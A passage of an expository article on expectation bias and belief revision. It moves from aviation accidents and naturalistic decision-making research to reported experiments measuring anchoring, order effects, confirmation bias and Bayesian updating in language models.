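- Taxiway lights look different from runway lights.
- Other aircraft were standing on the strip. The pilots told investigators that they had not seen them, though something had not looked right.
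- The instrument landing system, a radio guide to the runway, could have shown that the aircraft was off to one side. The pilots had not tuned it.

The NTSB named expectation bias as a contributing factor, along with the untuned radio, poor coordination between the pilots, and fatigue (it was nearly 3 a.m. in Toronto). It also criticised how Air Canada presented the notices and the approach procedure. The cockpit voice recording might have shown what the pilots said during the approach, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that newer sound overwrote it before the airline understood how serious the event was. The account of what the pilots believed, and when they began to doubt it, therefore depends on their memories.

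Much of this came from missing information. A pilot who doesn't know about the closure starts with a badly wrong prior and can reason sensibly from it to the wrong strip. The only evidence the pilots could have seen and misread was the lights and the waiting aircraft, and they said they hadn't seen the aircraft. They did act on their unease, while the Comair pilots mentioned theirs and carried on. Accident investigators have only one flight in each case, so they can't show why the crews responded differently. To find out, researchers would have to fly many crews through the same approach in a simulator and change one cue at a time, such as whether the crew reads a clear notice of the closure or whether there are aircraft on the taxiway.

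### How experts recognise a situation

Researchers in naturalistic decision making study how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and with poor information. The psychologist Gary Klein helped found the field in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a survey he wrote for the US Army, Klein (1997) recalls that the commanders said they had compared no options, though his team had expected them to compare at least a few. The commanders made more than 80% of their decisions in under a minute, usually by thinking of one workable action and taking it.

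Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. An incident in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) illustrates its steps. A fire commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building, looks through a basement window and sees that the laundry chute is burning.

1. *Recognition.* He identifies the situation as a familiar type, a fire climbing a shaft. With the type come the cues worth watching, a reasonable goal, an expectancy about what will happen next and a typical response.
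2. *Mental simulation.* The typical response is to send crews to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above. If he has any doubt, he imagines how that would go in this building. He repairs a flaw if he can, and otherwise considers the next most typical response. He is looking for something that will work, and he doesn't search for the best option.
3. *Action and expectancy.* He sends the crews in, expecting them to meet the fire on those floors.
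4. *Violated expectancy.* The crews report that the fire is already above them, and smoke begins to pour from the eaves. In Klein's model, an anomaly like this should make the commander question whether he has recognised the situation correctly. He should look for more information and try to build a story that explains everything he has seen. If two stories are possible, he should ask which is more plausible and consistent.

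The commander in the example concluded that the fire had reached the top floor and was spreading along it. He called for a second unit and switched his crews from fighting the fire to searching for residents. Everybody got out, but the fire gutted the building.

In the model, expectations can protect people as well as mislead them. People who have no idea what should happen next can't be surprised, so nothing prompts them to think again. The Comair crew expected a lit runway and noticed that it was unlit, but they did not reconsider whether they had recognised the runway correctly. Klein's 1997 account describes what competent people do once an anomaly makes them doubt, but not how large the anomaly must be. It therefore explains the crew's mistake in hindsight better than it could have predicted it.

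The evidence for the recognition-primed decision model mostly concerns how people decide, not how well they decide. Klein reports that the model accounted for 50% to 95% of experienced people's decisions in studies of firefighters, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and military planners. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from ShadowBox Training, a company that sells training based on this research, gives the count for firefighters as 117 of 134 decisions. Most of the exceptions came from one fire that lasted several days and was outside the firefighters' experience. Many of these figures rest on what people remembered in interviews. Klein later accepted that researchers cannot expect people to explain accurately why they made a decision, and that interviews provide only a basis for inference.

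One of the studies Klein cites looked at real air-defence incidents on Aegis cruisers, the same type of ship as the Vincennes. Commanding officers and their tactical officers compared options less than 5% of the time. They relied mainly on recognising the situation, so if their first identification was wrong, they would seldom compare it with an alternative that might expose the error.

### Explaining away what does not fit

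Klein and his colleagues later developed the data/frame theory to describe how people keep or change their understanding as information comes in. *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges* (Hoffman, 2015) lists it among the field's theoretical contributions. A frame is whatever ties a person's observations together, such as a diagnosis, a story or a mental map. A few observations suggest a frame, which then guides what the person looks for and treats as relevant data, so people interpret information as they gather it.

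People use observations that fit their frame to fill it in. When an observation doesn't fit, they can question the frame, compare it with another or build a new one. They can also keep the frame by explaining the observation away, for example by deciding that the gauge is faulty, the report is out of date or the case is an exception.

A medical case in *Decision Making in Action* illustrates how the way people frame a problem affects which data they notice. A banker woke one night with agonising pain in the lower left side of his face. A hospital doctor suspected stress from work. A dentist replaced two decaying fillings, which the book places on the right side, and an endodontist then did a root canal on a third tooth, but the attacks got worse. A neurologist recognised a nerve disorder, trigeminal neuralgia, within five minutes, and the right drug stopped the pain within two weeks. The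 stress and the decaying fillings were real, but each specialist had found a problem of the kind he knew how to treat. When one treatment failed, another of the same sort followed before anyone tried a different frame.

Explaining away one observation is often reasonable, but doing it repeatedly without adding up the exceptions is dangerous. Suppose a crew is 95% sure of its position, which is odds of 19 to 1, and meets five independent oddities, each twice as likely if the crew is wrong about its position as if it is right. Any one of them lowers the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%, so the crew can reasonably dismiss it. All five together lower the odds to 19/32, or about 37%. A crew that compares each oddity with its original 95%, and then forgets it, will remain confident when it should think it is probably in the wrong place.

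Berman and Dismukes describe conditions that make this easy. In June 1999 an American Airlines crew approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm closed in. Controllers passed on reports of shifting winds, then gusts, heavy rain and poor visibility. The weather radar pointed away from the storm for several minutes. Put together afterwards, the reports showed that the storm had arrived, but the pilots received them in fragments while flying a demanding approach, more than 16 hours after waking. The plane ran off the runway after landing, and 11 people died. Berman and Dismukes suggest two explanations, which predict the same behaviour in this crash: the crew's expectation made them less sensitive to the reports, and holding and combining so many fragments may exceed what human memory can manage.

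### Whether to call it a bias

The psychologist Marvin Cohen objected to calling patterns like these biases. In *Decision Making in Action* he set out six challenges to the then-dominant view he called rationalist, in which researchers compare people's decisions with a formal model and treat departures from it as errors. He questioned how researchers identify these errors, what causes them and how much harm results. Orasanu and Martin draw on his work to argue that an apparently irrational shortcut is often a response to a problem too complex to compute, and isn't necessarily defective given the limits on time and information.

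Explaining away is a good test of his position, because Bayes' rule sometimes requires it. An experienced pilot should largely ignore a warning light that comes on almost as often when nothing is wrong as when something is. An observer who doesn't know the light's history would see only a pilot dismissing contrary evidence. To show that the pilot was biased, a researcher has to know what the pilot had learned about the light, and accident files rarely record that. A crash is also weak evidence that the decision was bad, because, as Orasanu and Martin point out, one aircraft may land safely in conditions that cause the next to crash.

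But this defence doesn't cover every error. In anchoring experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others, people first answer whether the average German car costs more or less than some figure, and then estimate the average price. Raising the first figure from $30,000 to $100,000 should raise the estimates by as much as $35,000. If the experimenter chose the figure arbitrarily, no background knowledge about cars could justify the shift. Inconsistency is another such error. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases the models almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on, because a model applies the same weights every time.

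Cohen's critique is therefore most persuasive where the contrary evidence comes from a source of uncertain quality, as it did for the Gettysburg crew, whose identification system was faulty. It is much weaker where irrelevant information changes people's judgments, or where people judge the same facts differently on different days. Researchers can test for both problems without knowing the right answer.

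### When experience can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein came from opposite sides of this dispute and spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they mostly agreed. Both held that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues to what is going on, and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

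Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and found cues that medical textbooks had not yet listed. Experts who forecast political events years ahead fail the first condition, and in a long study they did no better than well-read amateurs. People can also learn the wrong lesson from a regular environment. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them himself. He felt their tongues to check his hunches and didn't wash his hands between patients.

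A person's confidence does not indicate whether the conditions hold. It tends to depend on how consistent their information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very certain. The repeated reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending may have had this effect.

Under these conditions, airline pilots should be very good at ordinary landings and takeoffs, which they practise constantly in a regular environment. But few pilots line up on the wrong runway, so almost none learn from experience what it looks like. Klein and Kahneman call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Pilots also get misleading feedback from risky approaches. Berman and Dismukes argue that because most rushed approaches end in a safe landing, pilots learn to see the limits as more cautious than necessary. They think almost any experienced crew would be vulnerable to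 similar errors if it knew only what the accident crews knew at each moment.

The conditions are also useful for checking claims about machines. Practice on a very large number of tasks doesn't guarantee that a language model meets the second condition, because the tasks may include few cases in which the obvious reading was wrong and feedback exposed the error.

### Training and other remedies

Kahneman and Klein credit the Vincennes disaster and the Navy research program that followed it, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, with giving naturalistic decision making its identity as a field, although the Army had been funding such research since 1985. Klein argued that because experts rarely compare options, instructors who insist on formal comparison will confuse people or lose their attention, and should instead train people to size up situations. The Army revised a field manual to encourage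 recognition alongside analysis. The Aegis study supports Klein's account of how officers decide, but it did not measure whether training makes them less likely to misidentify an aircraft, which a remedy for scenario fulfillment would have to do.

Airlines put more of their effort into having one pilot catch the other's mistake. Crew resource management training teaches pilots to share tasks, speak up and question each other. The NTSB had asked the regulator in 1990 to make this training compulsory for large airlines. In 31 of the 37 accidents in its 1994 review, somebody had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error. Nobody challenged 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors, and 20 of those 28 were failures to act. The board thought that a first officer would find these especially hard to question. When a captain keeps going, there may be no obvious moment to object, and an objection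 can sound like a challenge to the captain's authority.

After the Comair crash, the board proposed remedies that depend less on people's willingness to doubt. Pilots would have to confirm the runway before entering it and again before takeoff. Cockpit equipment would show the aircraft moving on a map of the airport or sound an alert. Controllers would withhold takeoff clearance until the aircraft had crossed every runway in its path. These measures put the relevant evidence in front of people when they need it, whatever they expect, but would not help someone who sees the evidence and explains it away.

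Berman and Dismukes address that problem more directly. They want crews to state the threat, its signs and their plan, and then ask how they would discover a false assumption and whether they would discover it in time to act. Crews must do this before the workload builds up. This advice is more specific than telling people that biases exist, which has had no consistent effect in the studies Heller reviewed. Pilots decide in advance what would change their minds, so they have an expectation to check later. Berman and Dismukes also want airlines to make the limits for a stable approach firm rules, so that pilots don't have to weigh safety against the schedule during the descent.

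The article reports no trial of these questions. A fair trial would give them to some crews and not to others, and would include approaches where the original plan was still right, because otherwise crews who abandoned every approach would get a perfect score. Orasanu and Martin add that a remedy can lead people to take more risks, citing anecdotal evidence that pilots "push the envelope" when new safety measures are introduced, much as some motorists drove faster once seat belts became compulsory.

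## Experiments on first impressions

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times and change only what comes first, whereas accident investigators can't rerun a flight with a different briefing. Researchers also know exactly what the model read and in what order, which the Vincennes investigators had to reconstruct partly from witnesses' memories. Whether a change in the answers is an error depends on how relevant and reliable the early information was. For example, a model should ignore a random number but give some weight to a colleague's diagnosis.

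### Numbers that should not matter

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote 100 questions to test anchoring. In 60 of them the model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than some figure, for example whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the quantity. The researchers asked each question 100 times with a high figure and 100 times with a low one. They measured the effect with an index that psychologists use for people:

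anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500 fjords and the median estimates are 900 and 1,500. The index is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, which is 600/2,000, or 0.3. Zero means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. GPT-4o scored 0.34, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.28. A very small Llama model scored 0.62. Huang and colleagues dropped minus signs, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchors would also get a positive score.

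These anchors are somewhat informative. People rarely ask whether a country has more than 2,500 of something if it has 12, so a model with little idea of the answer could reasonably move towards the figure. The other 40 questions avoid this problem by mentioning an unrelated number, such as the one a slot machine stopped on, before asking for something like the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o's answers changed markedly on 13% of these questions, compared with 37% of the higher-or-lower ones, though the researchers used a different threshold for each type.

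Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the two cases more cleanly, and on newer models. The same number appeared either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang's index compares ratios, so that large and small quantities count equally:

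log anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. Estimates of 105 and 98 give an index of about 0.1, while estimates of 145 and 69 give about 0.9. When the anchors were random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, so it more or less repeated the number it had just seen.

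The low scores are less reassuring than they look, because Jhang's pilot questions showed that GPT-6.1 Sol could often answer correctly already, which made an anchor unlikely to change its answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises a related finding by Owusu and Feldman that models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them.

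Tasks without a known answer are a harder test. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev answered nine trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and got every one right in all 500 attempts. Researchers also gave Jev a fixed account of a shoplifting case, preceded by a line stating the total of two dice. Changing the total changed the average criminal sentence that Jev's answers implied, which was an error because the dice had nothing to do with the theft. Dice have also influenced experienced legal professionals in the same kind of experiment.

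### Reasoning and warnings

Huang and colleagues found the least anchoring in their two reasoning models, but those models also differed from the others in size and training. Kraishan (2026) made a closer comparison in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Seven models read 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases, each with and without the detail meant to cause the bias. Kraishan scored the change in a model's average choice as a share of the scale, so a move from 5 to 6.5 on an 11-point scale counts as 0.15. Anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' choices in the same direction as people's. On the confirmation bias items, all seven shifted in the opposite direction.

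Kraishan could turn reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases overall, and more reasoning did not reduce anchoring. But both models reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 reasoning tokens (words or word fragments) whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude averaged at most 620. An agent on a long task may produce far more, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit there.

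Prompts meant to reduce anchoring have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues told two small models to think "carefully and cautiously". On the higher-or-lower questions, one model stayed as anchored as before and the other became slightly more so. Asking the models to set a standard for a good answer before giving one worked better on those questions, and cut the share of questions that showed anchoring in the Llama model from 38% to 19%. But on the questions with unrelated numbers, both models did worse. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. In Kraishan's experiment, telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items. That is promising for a one-line instruction, but with only five items it could be chance (p = .057).

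None of these prompts mentions anchoring. An instruction to ignore the information is closer to a warning, and Jhang cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored despite one. Jhang's own experiment on hindsight gave a different result. Jhang told models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set that aside and estimate how likely the outcome had been. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than when they had not seen the outcome. Without the instruction to set it aside, Sonnet's estimates were about four points higher. So the instruction affected Sonnet, and the models may have overcorrected, although Jhang does not identify the cause.

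### Told that the code is safe

Code review is the closest parallel to a crew that has been told what to expect. The model receives an expectation and then all the evidence against it, because the security flaw is in the code it reads. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with a known flaw and 250 repaired files. Each model reviewed every file with a neutral prompt and with several prompts that suggested an answer. The strongest reassurance was that the code was free of a particular type of flaw.

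| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral prompt | Flawed files flagged, told safe | Repaired files flagged, neutral prompt | Repaired files flagged, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
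| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Every model flagged fewer of the flawed files, although Opus 4.5's seven-point drop was not statistically significant. A vaguer suggestion that the code was secure lowered the detection rates of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 by less than two points each.

The figures for repaired files change how this loss should be interpreted. With the neutral prompt, five of the six models flagged almost everything, so a high detection rate required little skill. The researchers checked 240 of the flags on repaired files and found that a quarter pointed to real, unrelated bugs. When told that the code was safe, Sonnet 4.5 flagged fewer files overall but distinguished flawed files from repaired ones better, with the gap between their flag rates growing from about 2 points to 21.

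The researchers also checked whether the models' explanations named the actual flaw. Sonnet 4.5's explanations did so in 42% of detections with the neutral prompt and 58.5% when the prompt said the code was safe. Multiplied by the detection rates, these figures mean that Sonnet correctly identified the flaw in roughly 41% of files without the reassurance and 44% with it. Most of the alarms it stopped raising had been raised for the wrong reason. The prompt had named a type of flaw, which may have helped by narrowing the search. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, nearly stopped raising alarms when told that the code was safe, and identified only eight of the 247 flaws.

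*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic briefing, in which the prompt reported that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE. The study used 435 flawed pieces of C and C++ code and a repaired version of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed code after a VULNERABLE verdict than after a SAFE one, but also 32 points more of the repaired code. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increases were 4 and 5 points. GPT-5.2 flagged 9 points less of the flawed code and 11 points less of the repaired code after a VULNERABLE verdict. The verdict mainly changed how readily the models flagged code, without making them much better or worse at telling flawed code from repaired code. The models had only ten words to explain each answer, which may have limited their reasoning.

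Shahriar and colleagues are too strict in arguing that an earlier verdict should not matter in a security review, because a scanner's verdict is normally evidence. Suppose half of all code is flawed, and a scanner labels 30% of flawed code and 90% of sound code SAFE. A SAFE verdict then lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 25%. A reviewer who can't tell from the code whether it is flawed should raise fewer alarms after such a verdict. The researchers assigned the verdicts without regard to the code, but the models had no way to detect that.

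A model has locked on only if it can recognise the flaw but misses it because of the briefing. In one possible case from Alexopoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 noticed with the neutral prompt that a program failed to sanitise user input, but missed the same flaw when told that the code was secure. Because a model's answers also vary from run to run, only repeated runs on the same file can show that the briefing made the difference.

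The same problem affects another result from Shahriar and colleagues. Sonnet 4.6 detected almost the same number of flaws whether the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer or to a new junior developer. But its verdicts differed on 27 flaws, of which it caught 12 only when the code was attributed to the junior developer and 15 only when it was attributed to the engineer. The researchers interpret this as two opposing biases that cancel out, but random variation would also produce a nearly even split.

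A number in the briefing can also bias what a model reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), researchers told models how many errors a passage contained before the models looked for them, and some of these counts were false. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models reported totals close to the number in the prompt. Two Gemini models continued to report too few errors, so their apparent resistance may only reflect a tendency to undercount. It is reasonable to trust a count from the person who sets the task at first, but the models could have checked it by listing the errors.

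### The same evidence in a different order

Changing only the order of the evidence avoids the question of how much weight a briefing deserves, because the model ends up with the same facts either way. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used trial records from 1674 to 1913 from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A model played the court, receiving the evidence in three rounds and deciding after each whether to convict. One version presented the evidence that most favoured the prosecution first, and the other reversed the order.

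Cheng and colleagues report that models convicted more often when the strong prosecution evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. They interpret this as a primacy effect, in which models discount later evidence that contradicts an early commitment. Their most striking figures don't support that interpretation. GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after the first round of the prosecution version and 22% after the first round of the defence version, but the two courts had heard different evidence by then and should have disagreed. Only a gap that remains after the third round is an order effect, and the paper shows that gap in a graph without figures. Cheng and colleagues also report that convictions fell sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence, so the models were using the later evidence, though perhaps not enough.

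*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes a simpler test with models that answer questions from supplied documents. The researchers gave the models equal amounts of evidence for and against a claim and reversed the order. When the supportive documents came first, the models generally stayed closer to what they had believed before reading. The models' beliefs changed little when they wrote out their reasoning.

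The same researchers found that several paraphrases of one document often persuaded a model almost as much as several independent documents. A paraphrase adds almost no evidence once the reader has seen the original, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

In *Ask WhAI* (2025), agents played the doctors in a simulated clinical case and rated how strongly they believed in a diagnosis. The ratings varied with the order in which the specialists saw the case. For example, the rheumatologist's rating differed depending on whether a psychiatrist or a neurologist had seen the case earlier. That difference could be justified, since the two contribute different information. Order itself explains the difference only if the ratings still differ after the same specialists have all been heard.

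### Tasks given piece by piece

Users often explain what they want over several messages, so a model can guess too early. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks, given either as one complete instruction or in pieces. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the instructions came in pieces. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. They lost some ability, but mainly they became much less reliable. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be different for current ones.

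This looks like premature commitment, but *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of that diagnosis. It argues that an early assumption is not simply a mistake, because a tentative answer gives the user something to correct. The simulated users in the 2025 experiment never corrected anything and only supplied the next detail.

A real user's silence would be informative. Suppose a model thinks its assumption has a 50% chance of being right, and that users object to 60% of wrong assumptions and to no right ones. If the user carries on without objecting, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the model's confidence should rise to 71%. In the experiment, silence was not evidence that the assumption was right, so a model that reasoned this way would grow more confident in its mistakes even though its logic was sound.

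The 2026 researchers also rewrote the users' messages to make their intentions explicit, and the models recovered much of their lost performance. That doesn't show why they failed before. Rewriting removes the misleading omissions, but it may also spare the models the work of combining scattered details, a difficulty that Berman and Dismukes raised about the crew at Little Rock.

The lack of any objection is weaker evidence that an agent is right when the agent works mainly through software tools. Nobody corrects a wrong diagnosis when an agent reads a log file, so finding no contrary evidence there should make the agent more confident only if the log would have recorded the problem.

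## Experiments on revising a belief

Several research teams have tested how models revise a conclusion when given a new fact. The teams compare the revision with what logic or probability requires.

### A conclusion that holds by default

Many everyday rules have exceptions. Birds generally fly, so it is reasonable to conclude that a particular bird flies until you learn that it is a penguin. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) wrote a program that generates such problems and works out the correct answer after each new fact. The problems use invented names, so a model can't answer from memory.

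In an item assembled from the paper's own sentence patterns, the model reads that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. Does this support the conclusion that the Zibber is made of titanium? The correct answer is "yes". The model then reads one more fact, such as one of these:

| New fact | Effect on the conclusion | Correct answer now |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is made of titanium | Strengthens it | Yes |
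| The Zibber is an exception to the rule | Weakens it | No |
| The Zibber is red | None | Yes |

To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the turns on which a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after the two kinds of relevant fact:

bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after contrary facts

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on two types of problem. "Default" problems are chains of rules like the one about tools. In "inheritance" problems, a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it. These are the results for seven of the ten set-ups:

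| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy after supporting facts (default) | Accuracy after contrary facts (default) | Gap (default) | Gap (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 0.364 |
| Gemma-4-12B | No | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.082 | 0.179 |
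| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | No | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.007 | 0.307 |

The gap was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and problem type that the researchers could test. They report gaps on default problems from 0.082 for Gemma-4-12B to 0.935 for GPT-5.1. But the 17 also include Qwen3-32B with reasoning, whose gap of 0.008 is too small to matter.

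A habit of answering "yes" could produce the same pattern. Always answering "yes" would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every contrary one, for a gap of 1, and GPT-5.1 came close to that on default problems. On inheritance problems it revised correctly after 71% of contrary facts, so it did not say "yes" to everything. But those problems used a different prompt, so the habit could be specific to one format.

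The analysis doesn't examine turns where a model has answered "no" and then reads a fact that restores the conclusion. Those turns would show whether the model tends to say "yes" or to repeat its last answer, since only the first tendency would produce the correct answer.

The scoring may also exaggerate the bias. Models could answer "unknown", but Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", so a model that switches to "unknown" is marked wrong even though it has dropped its conclusion. This may explain why GPT-5-mini was right after only 20% of contrary facts, yet wrongly ended on its first answer in just 2% of the problems whose correct answer changed between start and finish.

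The prompt told every model to output a single word, and only GPT-5-mini and one version of Qwen3-32B could reason before doing so. Qwen3-32B was the only model tested both with and without reasoning, and reasoning raised its accuracy after contrary facts from 31% to 87%. Its accuracy after supporting facts fell by about nine points, which accounts for a small part of the narrower gap between the two. GPT-5-mini still had a large gap on default problems, so reasoning does not always eliminate the gap. The figure of 0.935, though, comes from a model that had to answer immediately.

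### Recognising an effect without applying it

On default problems, Sadhu and colleagues also asked the models whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the contrary facts as weakening but answered the main question correctly after only 20% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. The researchers took this to mean that the models understood the evidence but failed to apply it.

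The models had answered the main question first, so they might have chosen a label to match an answer they had already given. When Sadhu and colleagues asked six models the question about the effect first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at spotting weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80% to 41%. They concluded that the original order had made these models appear to understand more than they did. The six models did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the two most striking cases.

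The bias persisted after the order changed. Five of the six gaps stayed about the same or grew, and Gemma-4-MoE, which had shown no gap on default problems, now had a gap of 0.259.

The two answers don't always conflict. Someone can accept that a fact weakens a conclusion and still think the conclusion is true, like the agent that rightly lowered its confidence in a database fault from 99% to 93%. In DERELAB, a single exception defeats a conclusion outright, but a model that reads "weaken" in the ordinary sense could answer "weaken" and "yes" without contradicting itself.

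### Rules for changing one's mind

DERELAB checks one conclusion at a time, but a new fact can affect many beliefs. The best-known theory of how a whole set of beliefs should change is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, they set it out in a 1985 paper and it still forms the core of the field. The theory represents beliefs as sentences and lays down postulates, or rules, for revising them. *AGM-Bench* tests models on six:

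- Success: accept the new information.
- Consistency: don't end up with beliefs that contradict each other.
- Inclusion: add nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together.
- Vacuity: if the new information contradicts nothing, keep all the old beliefs.
- Extensionality: respond in the same way to two statements that mean the same thing logically.
- Preservation: leave unrelated beliefs alone.

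The benchmark also includes rules for making several revisions in a row. Seven models worked through 2,400 artificial scenarios. They nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they regularly broke the inclusion and preservation rules. An agent making this kind of mistake might learn that a security certificate had expired and rightly stop blaming the database, but also discard a correct belief about which server handles payments.

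When models had to revise their beliefs repeatedly, they sometimes kept information that a later message had retracted or dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated. Agents may have the same problem because they revise at every step, although both models date from early 2025.

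The success rule is a poor standard when evidence may be unreliable, because it requires a model to accept whatever it is told. An agent that followed it would have believed the faulty identification system on the Gettysburg. An agent that uses probabilities can instead trust a report only as much as its source is reliable.

### Updates of the wrong size

Poker provides graded evidence, because a bet makes some hands more likely without proving anything. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B play a two-player version and recorded 1,084 of its beliefs about its opponent's cards. They compared these beliefs with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards the opponent could be holding and one that also applied Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions.

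The model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the calculated figure was 66%. It changed its beliefs as the game went on, but the changes were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06).

Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", which is confusing because "inertia" suggests that the model's beliefs moved too little. The problem was that the model didn't distinguish strong evidence from weak. Its beliefs were only very slightly closer to the answer that ignored the opponent's actions.

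The same model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved differently in another study of games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares how the model updates its internal beliefs, rather than its stated ones, with the updates that Bayes' rule requires. In repeated games, the model's updates were about the right size in the early rounds and too small later on. So the model doesn't consistently revise too much or too little. Meta released it in 2024, and neither result is strong evidence about current models.

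### When the problem supplies the numbers

Reasoning models do far better when given the strength of each piece of evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with an invented science called ProteinWorld. The model runs up to six experiments to identify which of eight types a protein is. The prompt gives the prior probability of each type and the distributions needed to calculate how likely any result is. The names and numbers are new in every world, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

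The researchers measured how far a model's probabilities were from the correct ones with a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over hypotheses of p(correct) × ln[p(correct) / p(model)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the agent in the payments example stayed at 80% when it should have fallen to 33%, the divergence would be 1/3 × ln(0.333/0.8) + 2/3 × ln(0.667/0.2), or about 0.51.

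Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested diverged widely after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points below a Bayesian program's. The newer models often picked the right protein but gave it far too much or too little probability.

Three of the models could reason, and with reasoning switched on, their divergence stayed close to zero regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian program throughout. The models set up the calculation correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

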